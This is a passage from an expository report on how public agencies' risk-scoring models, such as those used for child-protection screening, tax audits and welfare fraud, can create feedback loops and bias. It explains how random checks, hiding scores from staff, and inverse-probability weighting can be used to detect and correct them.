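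The Swiss migration authority hid an algorithm's part in its decisions during a trial reported in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026). The algorithm recommends which canton a refugee should live in. Neither the placement officers nor the refugees knew which cases were in the treatment group, which guarded against officers treating the two groups differently. The researchers measured the share of months that adults were employed over the next three years. Employment is a safer outcome than a refused advance, because placement officers do not decide who gets a job.

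### How closely staff follow a score they can see

Hiding a score from officials is worthwhile only if seeing it would change their decisions. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from American child protection, where several agencies show a score to the staff who choose which reports to investigate.

Until February 2019, a software fault at Allegheny County's hotline returned zeros for parts of some families' histories, so the scores staff saw were often wrong and usually too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared these scores with those the model would have produced from correct data. Decisions moved closer to the scores after the tool arrived, but staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They often sent a report for investigation even when the displayed score understated the risk. However, they showed a slight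 tendency to follow a wrong score when closing the report needed a supervisor's approval.

This is good evidence that hotline workers were not simply following the scores. They didn't know about the fault, but they had just heard the caller's account and could look up the records that the software had misread. Officials with less time or less information might do worse.

Experience also seems to affect how closely screeners follow the scores. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compares two groups of screeners, using Allegheny referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. Senior screeners had handled at least 300 referrals before the tool was introduced and at least 300 after, while newer screeners had only ever worked with it. The newer screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely, and senior screeners investigated more often at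 the same score. The researchers found no evidence that either group was better at compensating for the fault. Screeners were not randomly assigned to the groups, so the difference may partly reflect who stays in the job. But if it comes from experience, the score's influence will grow as screeners who worked without it leave.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where staff discussed 207 reports. For some of these reports, the team could see a score from 1 to 20. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they tended to explain it away by saying that the model gave too much weight to old events or had no information about current ones. The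 researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. The county filmed these meetings soon after it began using the tool, so staff may have deliberated more carefully than usual, and their habits may have changed since.

A larger study found small effects that faded. In one big county in the western United States, a technical limitation let teams display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this difference to study about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. Each record covers one child in one referral, and the main regressions include only 6,845. The tool appears to have reduced investigations of low-risk referrals without increasing those of high-risk ones. The reduction came mostly in the early months.

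The morning and afternoon sessions were not equivalent to begin with, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. After the tool launched, morning teams investigated 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was 11 in both. The two sessions also received different mixes of allegations and callers. Adjusting for this shrank the extra reduction for low-risk referrals, compared with very-low-risk ones, from 13 percentage points to 7. Timestamps from before the launch were unreliable, so the researchers could not separate morning from afternoon sessions to check whether the gap between them had been stable.

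How an agency presents a score may affect decisions as much as the score itself. Haim and Vaithianathan compared referrals just above and below the points where the display changed colour. Where it changed from orange to red, marking "very high" risk, teams investigated more often and chose formal investigations more often. Most of the other colour changes made no difference. In Allegheny County, a high score sets the default to "investigate". The county's DHS cites interviews in which some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree. An agency that wants staff to treat a score as one piece of information among several should avoid attaching a default or an extra form to it.

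### Racial gaps with and without the score

The strongest argument for showing hotline staff a score is that it may make their decisions fairer. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined decisions made in Allegheny between August 2016 and July 2018. If the county had followed the tool automatically, it would have investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than White children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. Staff told the researchers that they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what the tool left out.

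The 20-point figure is hypothetical because the county has never used the tool without staff. It also depends on which scores the researchers treated as recommendations to investigate, since the tool gave no explicit recommendation for many cases. The comparison shows that staff improved on the tool in this respect, but it leaves open whether adding the tool improved on what staff did alone. Fogliato and colleagues found that introducing the tool had no significant effect on racial gaps.

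Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, reached a more favourable conclusion using data up to 2020, which cover later versions of the tool. Before the tool launched, staff investigated referrals involving Black children 11 percentage points more often than those involving White children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 percentage points, mostly among the high-risk referrals where the software may set the default. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool, so independent replication is desirable, but their method is reasonable. It compares the gap before and after the launch, and assumes that the two groups' investigation rates would otherwise have moved in parallel.

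The gap in removals from home within three months also fell, by about 1.7 percentage points, or 48%. (The county's 2024 summary gave 73%, from an earlier version of the study.) As a check, the study used reports of abuse as a comparison group, since Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of these whatever the score. This helps to rule out a general change in how the county treated Black and White families, but the comparison covers a shorter period because the county had deleted its records of these reports from before 2015.

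The removal gap fell after the county began showing the score to hotline staff, even though investigators and caseworkers never saw it. This is most likely because the score changed which families the hotline sent to investigators. A tool can therefore change the outcome it predicts even when the people who decide that outcome never see its score. Rittenhouse and colleagues also report that false positives and false negatives fell for both Black and White children. But they define both kinds of error by later removals, so that result depends partly on how the score affected removals.

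### Two trials with different outcomes

Two randomised trials show more directly what happens when an agency reveals a score. In the first, a large Colorado county let teams see the score for only some families. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 children whom the county randomised between November 2020 and March 2022. Each family kept its assignment for the whole trial, even if someone reported the family again. The model predicted removal within two years, but the teams used it only to decide whether to investigate, and the investigators did not have access to it.

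The researchers measured outcomes with hospital records, which the agency does not create. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17. That difference is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). These results are encouraging, but the true effect on injury admissions could easily be much smaller than 21%.

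The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more high-scoring families. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams from reconstructing the family's history, so they could concentrate on what the caller had just alleged, which the model did not use. Notes from the teams' discussions support this explanation. Where staff have important information that the model does not use, a visible score may be useful even if they never follow it mechanically.

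In the second trial, the score went to people closer to the predicted outcome. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. When supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records, more of the children at highest predicted risk entered foster care or received services, while little changed for children at lower risk. There were fewer later reports of maltreatment, and no sign that the score had widened racial disparities.

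In StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, Baron described the score as a nudge to pay closer attention to a family rather than an instruction to remove a child. A high score, Baron said, means the model predicts that a child will be removed within two years. If the extra attention led to more removals, the score made its own prediction more likely to come true.

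The extra placements may still have been right. Fewer later reports would be consistent with safer children, although a child in foster care is also less exposed to the home that prompted the first report. The agency's problem is that its own records would not distinguish a prediction that was correct from one that persuaded a supervisor. An invented example shows how the effect could build up. Suppose that 30% of a group of children would enter care if nobody saw a score, and that showing supervisors an estimate ŷ raises the rate to

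R(ŷ) = 0.30 + 0.25ŷ.

A model trained before anyone saw scores gives these children a 30% chance of entering care. Once supervisors see that score, 37.5% enter care. The agency retrains the model, which then predicts 37.5%, and 39.4% enter care. With further retraining, the prediction and the outcome both settle at 40%. The loop converges because each extra percentage point on the score adds only a quarter of a point to placements. The final model would pass a calibration test perfectly, even though a quarter of the placements it predicted happened only because supervisors saw the score.

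The agency could find the 30% by continuing to hide the score from staff in a random share of open cases, as the Northampton trial did, and training the next model only on those cases. This would be easier to defend than withholding an investigation, because every child would still have a caseworker. But if the trial's results hold up, some children would miss the benefit of a score that seems to help, and the agency would have to decide how many such cases it needs.

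The Colorado trial can't establish whether hiding the score from investigators kept it from affecting removals. Grimon and Mills found no significant effect on removals, but only 2% of children in their sample were removed. The trial had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 15% change, so it could have missed an effect like Northampton's. Haim and Vaithianathan provide a little more evidence. In their county, 0.36% of children (about 16) were removed within 75 days when teams had used the tool, compared with 0.13% (about 10) when they had not. This evidence is weak because the numbers of children are small and teams chose when to use the tool.

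### Showing the score at one stage and hiding it at the next

Scores are best shown early in a case, to people who have information the model lacks and who do not decide the outcome it predicts. Colorado's hotline teams meet these conditions, and the benefit there appeared in hospital records. The worst person to show a score to is the official whose decision the model predicts. Seeing a rating on an advance request would encourage the official to refuse it when the model had predicted a refusal, so DWP is right to hide the rating. DWP could recover some of the thoroughness lost by hiding it if officials used the same demanding checklist for every referral, whether flagged by the model or selected at random.

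Allegheny shows the score at the hotline and hides it afterwards, which gives it much of the benefit of both designs. But the fall in the removal gap suggests that the score still affects removals by influencing which families are investigated. To correct for that, an agency needs to check some cases the model did not select.

Research on hiding race from child-protection staff supports the same conclusion. *The Push for Racial Equity in Child Welfare* (Baron, Goldstein and Ryan, 2023) examined "blind removals", in which officials decide whether to remove a child without knowing the child's race. It found that Black children were over-represented in most foster care systems mainly because agencies investigated them more often. Once an investigation had begun, investigators removed Black and White children at similar rates. Hiding race during the removal decision can therefore do little about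 a difference that arose mainly from earlier decisions about whom to investigate. However, similar removal rates do not prove that investigators were fair. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan that compared children with the same potential for future maltreatment and attributed at most 19% of the unwarranted racial gap in placements to hotline screeners.

An agency that hides a score from investigators at the second stage also has to keep them from learning it in other ways. In the Colorado trial, teams usually wrote the score in their discussion notes, which an investigator could have read. Some investigators might also have sat on the team that discussed the family and seen the score there. Grimon and Mills heard of no case in which an investigator looked up the score, and found no marked change in how investigators behaved. Even so, storing the score in a separate field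 that investigators cannot open would be safer. Labels such as "high-risk protocol" also need to be hidden, since they reveal nearly as much as the score.

An agency can also have staff record their judgment before they see the score. Cheng and colleagues describe Allegheny screeners as assessing a call and making a recommendation before running the tool, after which a supervisor sees both the recommendation and the score. If the software saved and locked that first recommendation, the county could compare it with the final decision in each case and see how often the score changed the result, and for whom. This would cost the county almost nothing, and everyone who needs the score could still see it.

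According to StateScoop, Idaho planned to show risk scores both to the workers who take reports and to those who supervise open cases, starting with a pilot in January 2026 and expanding statewide in March. If a state did this and later trained a model on removals, nearly all of its recent records would come from staff who had seen a score. To avoid this, the state could withhold the supervision score in a random share of cases. It would need to do so from the first day, because it could not recreate those records later.

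## Keeping random checks and reweighting the records

An agency can learn how a score affects its decisions by hiding the score in a random share of cases, but only for cases that staff handle anyway. To learn about the cases its model does not select, the agency has to check a random sample of them.

No calculation can replace random checks, because the inspectorate has no outcomes for the premises it did not visit. It visited the 300 highest-ranked of its 1,000 premises and found 60 violations. Anywhere from none to all of the other 700 could be in violation, so on these records alone the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 76%. A model can still score those 700, but only by assuming that they resemble visited premises with similar features, and the inspectorate visited none like the home caterers.

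If software picks low-scoring premises at random for inspection, the inspectorate knows each one's chance of selection. The visited premises then differ from the others only by chance, and the inspectorate can calculate how large those differences are likely to be. Asking inspectors to choose a few themselves would be a poor substitute, since they would probably choose premises that looked suspicious for some other reason.

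### How many random checks an agency needs

To estimate a violation rate p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, an agency needs about

n = 1.96²·p(1 − p)/e²

random checks. It has to guess p in advance, from a pilot or from a similar agency's figures. For a rate of 2% and a margin of one percentage point, the formula gives 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98/0.01², or about 750 checks. Halving the margin takes four times as many, about 3,000. A small agency needs fewer, because it is sampling a larger part of its caseload. With only 2,000 cases in all, about 550 checks would do.

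The agency needs 750 checks in each group it wants to compare. Even then, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 1.4 percentage points, so the agency could easily miss a real difference between 2% and 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, it would need about 3,800 checks in each group. An agency that cannot do that many in one year can pool random checks from several years, provided that the rules and people's behaviour have not changed much.

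Random checks are also informative when they find no violations. If n checks find none, the true violation rate is probably below 3/n, which is 1% for 300 checks.

These numbers are for measuring a rate, which takes much less data than training a model. At a 2% violation rate, 750 checks will find about 15 violations, far too few to train a model with dozens of inputs. Most agencies will therefore also want to train on the cases their model selected, and they will need a way to combine the two kinds of record.

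### Counting each record by its chance of selection

Suppose areas A and B each have 1,000 premises, and 50 in each area have a violation. The inspectorate checks each premises in A with probability 0.9 and each one in B with probability 0.1, so on average it records 45 violations in A and 5 in B. Dividing each count by the probability of a check gives 45/0.9 = 50 and 5/0.1 = 50, the true number in each area.

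This is inverse-probability weighting, which counts each record in inverse proportion to the chance that the agency would check its case. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general method in 1952. If yᵢ is 1 when case i has a violation and 0 when it does not, and pᵢ is its chance of a check, the estimated rate among N cases is

(1/N)·Σ yᵢ/pᵢ,

where the sum runs over the checked cases. A case with a one-in-ten chance of a check enters the records one time in ten and counts ten times when it does, so on average it counts once. To train a model in the same way, the agency multiplies the model's error on each record, clean or not, by 1/pᵢ.

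In this example the inspectorate could have compared hit rates instead, since every premises in an area had the same chance of a visit. Weighting is necessary when the chances differ from case to case. Suppose a benefit office has 100,000 claims. It reviews the 1,000 with the highest scores and finds 200 incorrect, then reviews 750 of the other 99,000 at random and finds 15 incorrect. Each high-scoring claim was certain to be reviewed, so it counts once. Each randomly chosen claim had a 750 in 99,000 chance of review, so it counts 132 times, and the 15 errors represent 1,980. The office should estimate that 2,180 claims, or 2.2%, are incorrect. Without weights, the estimate would be 12.3%.

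The selection software has to save each case's probability of being selected when it chooses the cases, because the office may be unable to recalculate it after retraining the model or changing its rules.

### Discarding records from often-visited areas

Ensign and colleagues proposed a version of this correction that needs no weights. If police go to one area on 90% of days and the other on 10%, the agency discards 90% of the incidents they discover in the first area and 10% of those in the second. Of the 45 and 5 violations above, an average of 4.5 would remain in each area.

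In the urn model, an officer who discovers an incident draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two colours differ. If A's share of the balls is x, the chance of adding a ball for A is x·λ_A·(1 − x), and the chance of adding one for B is (1 − x)·λ_B·x. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so new records arrive in the ratio of the true rates, λ_A to λ_B, whatever A's current share.

The agency should filter only discovered incidents, because residents' reports arrive regardless of where the officer is. If reports follow the true rates, they also arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, so they need no correction. Ensign and colleagues also increase the weight of reports from the area the officer did not visit, which this calculation suggests is unnecessary.

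The correction was tested on the Oakland data by running the urn model 1,000 times for 1,000 simulated days. The area with the most recorded incidents should have received 56.7% of patrols when paired with the second-highest area, and 61.0% when paired with a randomly chosen one. Without the correction, when the model used only discovered incidents, that area ended up with all the patrols in both pairings. With the correction, its share settled around the right figures, even in the random pairing, where it began with 609 records and the other area with 7.

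Filtering PredPol's data in the same way corrected its predictions on average, but individual years still varied a good deal. Because a police force gets only one run, a correction that holds on average is of limited use to it.

Discarding records suits an agency that has bought a model and can change only the data it feeds in. An agency that controls the training code should use weights, because discarding leaves it with 9 records out of 50. The discarding rule also needs adjusting when there are more than two areas. If police visit three equally risky areas on 60%, 30% and 10% of days, discarding those percentages of each area's records would leave them in the ratio 24 to 21 to 9. The agency should keep a sixth of the records from the first area, a third from the second and all of them from the third.

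### When weighting fails

Weighting cannot correct for cases that had no chance of a check, because they leave no records to weight and their weights would require dividing by zero. This rules it out for many existing systems. In Ensign and colleagues' simulations, the officer chose an area by chance each day, so both areas always had some probability of a visit. A force that always patrols the twenty highest-scoring squares gives every other square no chance of a patrol, so it would have to add some random patrols before it could use the correction.

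Very small probabilities make the estimates unstable. In the two-area example, the estimate for A would fall between about 45 and 55 violations in most years, but the estimate for B could be anywhere from about 10 to 90. In the benefit office, 15 files account for 91% of the estimated errors, and one reviewer's mistake on a random file changes the total by 132. Capping the weights at, say, 50 would make the estimate steadier but reduce it to 950 incorrect claims, fewer than half the likely number. Setting a minimum probability before selecting the cases is better because it prevents any weight from becoming very large.

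Weighting also assumes that each check records the true outcome. If inspectors who think of A as a bad area record faults at 8% of its premises instead of 5%, they will write up 72 violations, and dividing by 0.9 gives an estimate of 80. Random selection does not prevent recording errors either. When the US tax agency audits people by post and gets no reply by the deadline, it generally disallows the item in question, so someone who moved or did not open the letter can be recorded as non-compliant. An agency should code "no reply" separately from "found incorrect" and leave it out of the training target.

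Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy may stop working if discovered and reported incidents do not follow the true crime rates. Weighting also does not remove the effect of a person's earlier investigations, because the model still uses them as inputs.

### Random audits at the US tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has the most developed system of random checks among the agencies discussed here. Each year its National Research Program selects about 15,000 tax returns at random within groups defined by income and tax credits, and examiners go through each return almost line by line. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), which IRS staff helped to write, explains that the agency uses the results to estimate the "tax gap", the tax that people owe but do not report, and to train a scoring system that helps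 select ordinary audits. A recent estimate of the tax gap was $441 billion.

The IRS does not train that scoring system on the ordinary audits, so an audit prompted by a high score cannot become evidence for the next version of the score. This almost completely closes the detection route for feedback. But it also leaves most of the agency's audits unused for training, since research audits made up only about 2% of audits of 2014 returns.

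Random audits can also reveal a pattern that targeted ones would hide. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) used the IRS's random audits to show that misreporting becomes more common as income rises, and that the top tenth of earners have the largest average corrections. But it also reports that the agency had recently been auditing the lowest earners at the same rate as the highest.

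Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used random audits to investigate a racial gap in IRS audit rates. They measured the gap using about 780,000 ordinary, non-random audits of 2014 returns. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They concluded that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for workers on low and middle incomes.

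The ordinary audits could not show whether Black claimants underreported more tax, because nobody knew what the unaudited claimants owed. For that, the researchers turned to nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014. By Bayes' rule, the audit rate among people of race j who underreport an amount k is

P(audit | j, k) = P(k | audit, j)·P(audit | j)/P(k | j).

Ordinary audits supply the two terms in the numerator, but only random audits can supply P(k | j), the share of all people of race j who underreport amount k. The calculation showed that Black claimants were audited more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

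The researchers then used the random audits to test other ways of choosing EITC claimants, keeping the overall audit rate the same.

| Method of choosing EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted overclaiming of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest predicted underreporting of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
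| Highest true underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The second row is close to the first, which supports the researchers' conclusion that much of the gap came from the IRS's decision to look for wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax. Targeting all unpaid tax would make audits more expensive, because the largest sums involve business income. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost the agency about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The IRS could not have learned any of this by reweighting its ordinary audits, because it chose them using the same target whose effects the researchers wanted to measure.

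### Combining random and targeted checks

The IRS selects its random and targeted audits separately. Henderson and colleagues tested whether one selection could serve both purposes. They treated random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and used each selection method to pick 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. Every method began with two years of random selection, and results arrived a year late, as they do in practice.

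| Selection method | Tax recovered | Average error in estimated non-compliance | Spread of the estimate between runs | Audits that changed the tax by less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted sums only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 10% random, the rest highest predicted sums | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Random, with better odds for higher predicted sums | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

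The last method sorts returns into bands by predicted risk, gives the riskier bands a higher chance of selection, and then draws returns at random within a band. Because every return has a known probability of selection, the agency can weight each result by the inverse of that probability. The resulting estimate is right on average but can be far from the true value in any one run. A different setting reduced the spread to 24.5% but recovered about $1 million less in tax.

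Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted sums brought in the most money, though not by a clear margin, so this test does not support the claim that a model needs continuing random checks to stay profitable. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes and the changing mix of taxpayers led by accident to audits of enough different returns, but they warn that this might not be enough in a larger population. The same method was much worse at measuring non-compliance. An error of 16.4% in a tax gap of $441 billion would be about $72 billion.

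*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) argues that insurers can learn the wrong characteristics of fraud because they usually investigate the most suspicious claims. It recommends choosing each claim with a probability proportional to its predicted chance of fraud. Suppose an insurer can investigate one of ten claims, and its model rates one at 40% and the other nine at 5% each. The suspicious claim would have a 47% chance of selection and each of the others about 6%. A public agency could use the same rule and would know in advance how to weight each record. Testing the rule on real claims is harder because it requires a random sample of investigated claims, which few insurers have.

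The problem is especially clear in customs, because new goods and new kinds of fraud keep arriving. Many customs offices already set aside a few inspections for random shipments. In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) studied a system whose inspection results become its next training data. They proposed spending most of the inspection budget on shipments likely to be fraudulent and the rest on those from which the model would learn most. In later tests on several years of data from four countries, each country needed a different share of these exploratory inspections, so an agency should be wary of copying another's percentage.

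Inspecting the most informative shipments may improve a model faster than inspecting random ones. But if the software always picks the shipments it rates most informative, the others have no chance of selection, so customs would still need some random inspections to estimate the overall rate of fraud.

### Rotterdam's mixed training data

Random checks lose most of their value if an agency mixes them with its other files. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by the risk that they had broken the rules, deliberately or not, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its training data. The city had trained the model on data about people it had already investigated, and retrained it every year. It had chosen some of those people at random, some through investigations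 of particular groups or anonymous tips, and some because the model had selected them earlier.

About half of the people in the training data had a recorded violation, compared with 21% in the random sample. The training data also included only 52 people under 27, although a representative set of that size would have had about 880. Age was still the model's most important input, and being young raised a person's score.

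Counting each of the 52 young people 17 times would restore their age group's share of the data but would not make the data representative. If the city had investigated most of them because of tips, the weights would multiply the influence of whatever had led people to inform on them. Rotterdam could have avoided the problem by recording in each file why it had investigated the person and testing the model only on the random sample.

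An internal evaluation found the model only 50% better than random selection. If that refers to the hit rate, about 32% of the people it selected had broken a rule, and the other 68% were investigated even though they had not. The City of Rotterdam last used the model in 2021 and later paused work on a successor. An independent committee reviewed the case in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023). It thought such profiling could be acceptable under strict conditions, and recommended combining it with random samples and expert selection to break feedback loops.

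### Amsterdam's reweighted model

Amsterdam took more care than Rotterdam and still abandoned its model. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants while finding a higher share of incorrect applications. Its model, Smart Check, used 15 inputs, none of them nationality or gender, to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy". The city's own staff made that judgment, which the city admitted was open to interpretation.

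Before using the model on live cases, Amsterdam ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people if they were not Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely if they had a non-Western nationality.

The city then reweighted the training data. Among applications that staff had considered worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to the others. Among the remaining applications, it did the opposite. The city chose these weights to make the shares of wrongly flagged people more equal, and on the earlier applications they removed most of the difference by nationality. Unlike inverse probability weights, they do not correct for who had been investigated in the past.

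Amsterdam then piloted the new model on all incoming applications for three months in 2023 (June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, April to July according to the city's register). The bias had reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations but hardly improved the hit rate. The city shelved it in late November 2023.

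The extra investigations probably happened because the model's threshold for referral was too low. More than half of the training files were labelled "investigation worthy", while staff had ordinarily flagged only about 7% of recipients. The model referred anyone with a score above 0.56. If the training files differed from real applications only in their share of positive cases, that score would correspond to a true probability of about 9%. Lighthouse Reports also thought the threshold was too low. The city could have set it properly using a random sample of applications.

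The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The applicants may have changed since 2021, the weights may have fit one set of files too closely, and some of the difference could be chance because the pilot was short. The city could not compare the model with its caseworkers during the pilot because the model had completely replaced them. If Amsterdam had sent a random share of applications through the old process, it could at least have distinguished a change in the applicants from a fault in the model.

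### Checking people who are under no suspicion

One objection to random checks is that they fall mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. At a violation rate of 2%, 735 of the 750 people in the sample would have broken no rules. Some of them would find the check frightening, and some might miss a deadline and lose money they were entitled to. The same objection applies to DWP's control group for Universal Credit advances.

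An agency should compare that number with the wrongful checks its model already causes. Suppose an office makes 10,000 targeted checks a year with a hit rate of 20%, so 8,000 find nothing. The 735 extra wrongful checks would prevent as many as they add within a year if they helped raise the hit rate by 7.4 percentage points, or within three years if they helped raise it by 2.5 points. They would do so much sooner if they showed that the model was no better than chance and the office stopped using it.

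The same calculation is much less favourable to a small agency. An office that makes 1,000 targeted checks a year would need to raise its hit rate from 20% to about 94% to make up for the random checks in one year, which is unrealistic. It should spread a smaller sample over several years, accept a wider margin of error or question whether it needs a model. The calculation also treats all checks as equally burdensome, although an IRS research audit is much more intensive than most ordinary audits.

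Random checks can also change how people behave afterwards. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) found in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* that face-to-face audits generally had strong positive effects on later tax reporting, while audits by post sometimes reduced compliance. Running a random sample by post, the cheapest method, may therefore make some of the people checked less compliant.

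Agencies can make random checks easier to bear. They can keep paying benefits during a check, use records they already hold before asking for documents, and exempt anyone they have checked from further random checks for several years. They can also tell people that they were chosen at random. El Aazani and colleagues suggest a small payment or other reward for people who cooperate, though a city would have to ensure that the payment did not reduce their benefits. Where old files contain enough evidence, an agency can re-examine a random sample of them without contacting anyone, as Amsterdam's experts did with the flagged applications.

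Some checks are too intrusive to impose at random. Few people would accept a child-protection agency investigating randomly chosen families when nobody had reported a concern. The agency may still be able to learn from chance differences in how it already handles cases. Suppose a hotline gives each new report to whichever worker is free, and one worker is stricter than another. Each receives 1,000 similar reports. Investigators confirm problems in 120 of the 400 reports that the lenient worker sends them, and in 150 of the 600 that the strict worker sends. The strict worker's extra 200 investigations therefore find 30 more problems, a rate of about 15% among these borderline reports, compared with 30% among the reports the lenient worker selected.

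This comparison requires no extra investigations, but it works only if reports reach workers by chance, with no supervisor steering the hard ones to experienced staff. The strict worker must also be willing to investigate whatever the lenient one would, and the investigators must apply the same standard to both workers' cases. Even then, the agency learns only about reports on which its workers disagree. For the 400 that neither would investigate, it has to rely on outcomes recorded outside the agency, such as injuries later treated in a hospital.

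## Testing a system in use for self-reinforcement

Random checks measure how well an agency's model selects cases in a given year. A feedback loop develops over several years, so the agency has to repeat the same tests on each version of the model and compare the results. Each sign of a loop in the table below can also have a cause unrelated to feedback, and an auditor should look for that cause before concluding that a loop exists.

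| Test | What a loop would look like | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare hit rates of flagged and random cases after each retraining | The flagged hit rate rises, but the model catches a smaller share of all violations | New kinds of violation, or chance |
| Count repeat flags | People whom the last check cleared keep coming back | Lasting circumstances that raise the score |
| Retrain without the agency's own history | Accuracy falls on the agency's files but hardly at all on random cases | Too few random cases |
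| Check appeals and reversals | Refusals of flagged cases are wrong more often than refusals of random ones | Differences in who appeals |
| Compare scores with harms that others record | Scores predict the agency's decisions better over time, and outside harms worse | Help that prevents the harm |

### Hit rates after each retraining

Suppose an agency with 20,000 cases flags 1,000 a year and checks some of the others at random. With its first model, 20% of the flagged cases have a violation, compared with 3% of the rest, so the model flags 200 of about 770 violations, or 26%. Two retrainings later, those rates are 24% and 4%, and the model flags 240 of about 1,000 violations, or 24%. An agency that tracked only the rate among flagged cases would report an improvement, although 190 more violations a year now go unflagged.

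A new kind of fraud absent from the old records would produce the same figures. Chance could also produce them, because with 750 random checks each time, the margin of error on the change from 3% to 4% is nearly two percentage points.

Stricter or more thorough staff can also raise the hit rate among flagged cases, though they should raise it among randomly selected cases as well. Neil Couling, DWP's head of fraud, told MPs that the hit rate in Universal Credit reviews had risen from around 20% to about 28% (Public Accounts Committee, *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25*, hearing transcript, 2025). He explained that the department had moved from a partial version of the review to the full one, and that its reviewers had gained experience. Either change could raise the hit rate even if the department had not improved how it chose claims.

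An agency can check whether retraining improved the model's selection of cases, or whether staff are just checking more strictly, by keeping the old model running for a few months after it retrains. It then sends staff a mix of cases flagged only by the old model and cases flagged only by the new one, without telling them which is which. If staff find more violations in the new model's cases, the retraining probably improved the selection. The Los Angeles police trial alternated between maps made by software and maps made by analysts for a similar reason.

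### People and places flagged again

If the same agency chose its 1,000 cases at random each year, about 50 of them would also have been selected the year before. A useful model will select far more repeat cases than that because many real problems last, so the auditor should look at the people whom last year's check cleared. If the model flags 300 of them again and only 4% have a violation, the same rate as among cases it did not flag, something other than risk is leading the model to flag them.

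People who were checked last year may be flagged again for reasons unrelated to the check. For example, if the model treats irregular working hours as suspicious, they will raise a person's score every year. To isolate the effect of the check, the agency can compare people just above last year's cut-off, who were checked, with people just below it, who had almost the same scores but were not checked. If each group has 200 people, and this year the model flags 60 of those above and 36 of those below, the difference is unlikely to be chance and most probably comes from records that the check created. Leaving out the people whose check found a violation makes the test stricter, because those who remain should be, if anything, less risky than the unchecked group.

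For patrols and inspections, the agency can track the share of visits that goes to the most-visited tenth of areas. A rising share suggests a loop, but it could also mean that violations have become more concentrated. A victim survey, or a survey of premises chosen at random, can help show which is happening.

### Retraining without the agency's own history

To test for self-reinforcement, the agency trains a second version of the model on the same records, with earlier checks, findings and sanctions removed. It should compare the two versions on randomly selected cases as well as on its ordinary files. In the ordinary files, a person's history can look more informative than it is because staff rely on it.

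If removing the history lowered the AUC from 0.78 to 0.70 on ordinary files but only from 0.66 to 0.65 on random cases, most of the history's apparent value would come from the agency's own decisions. If the AUC fell by as much on the random cases, the history would probably be a real sign of risk, provided it had not also influenced the staff who checked those cases.

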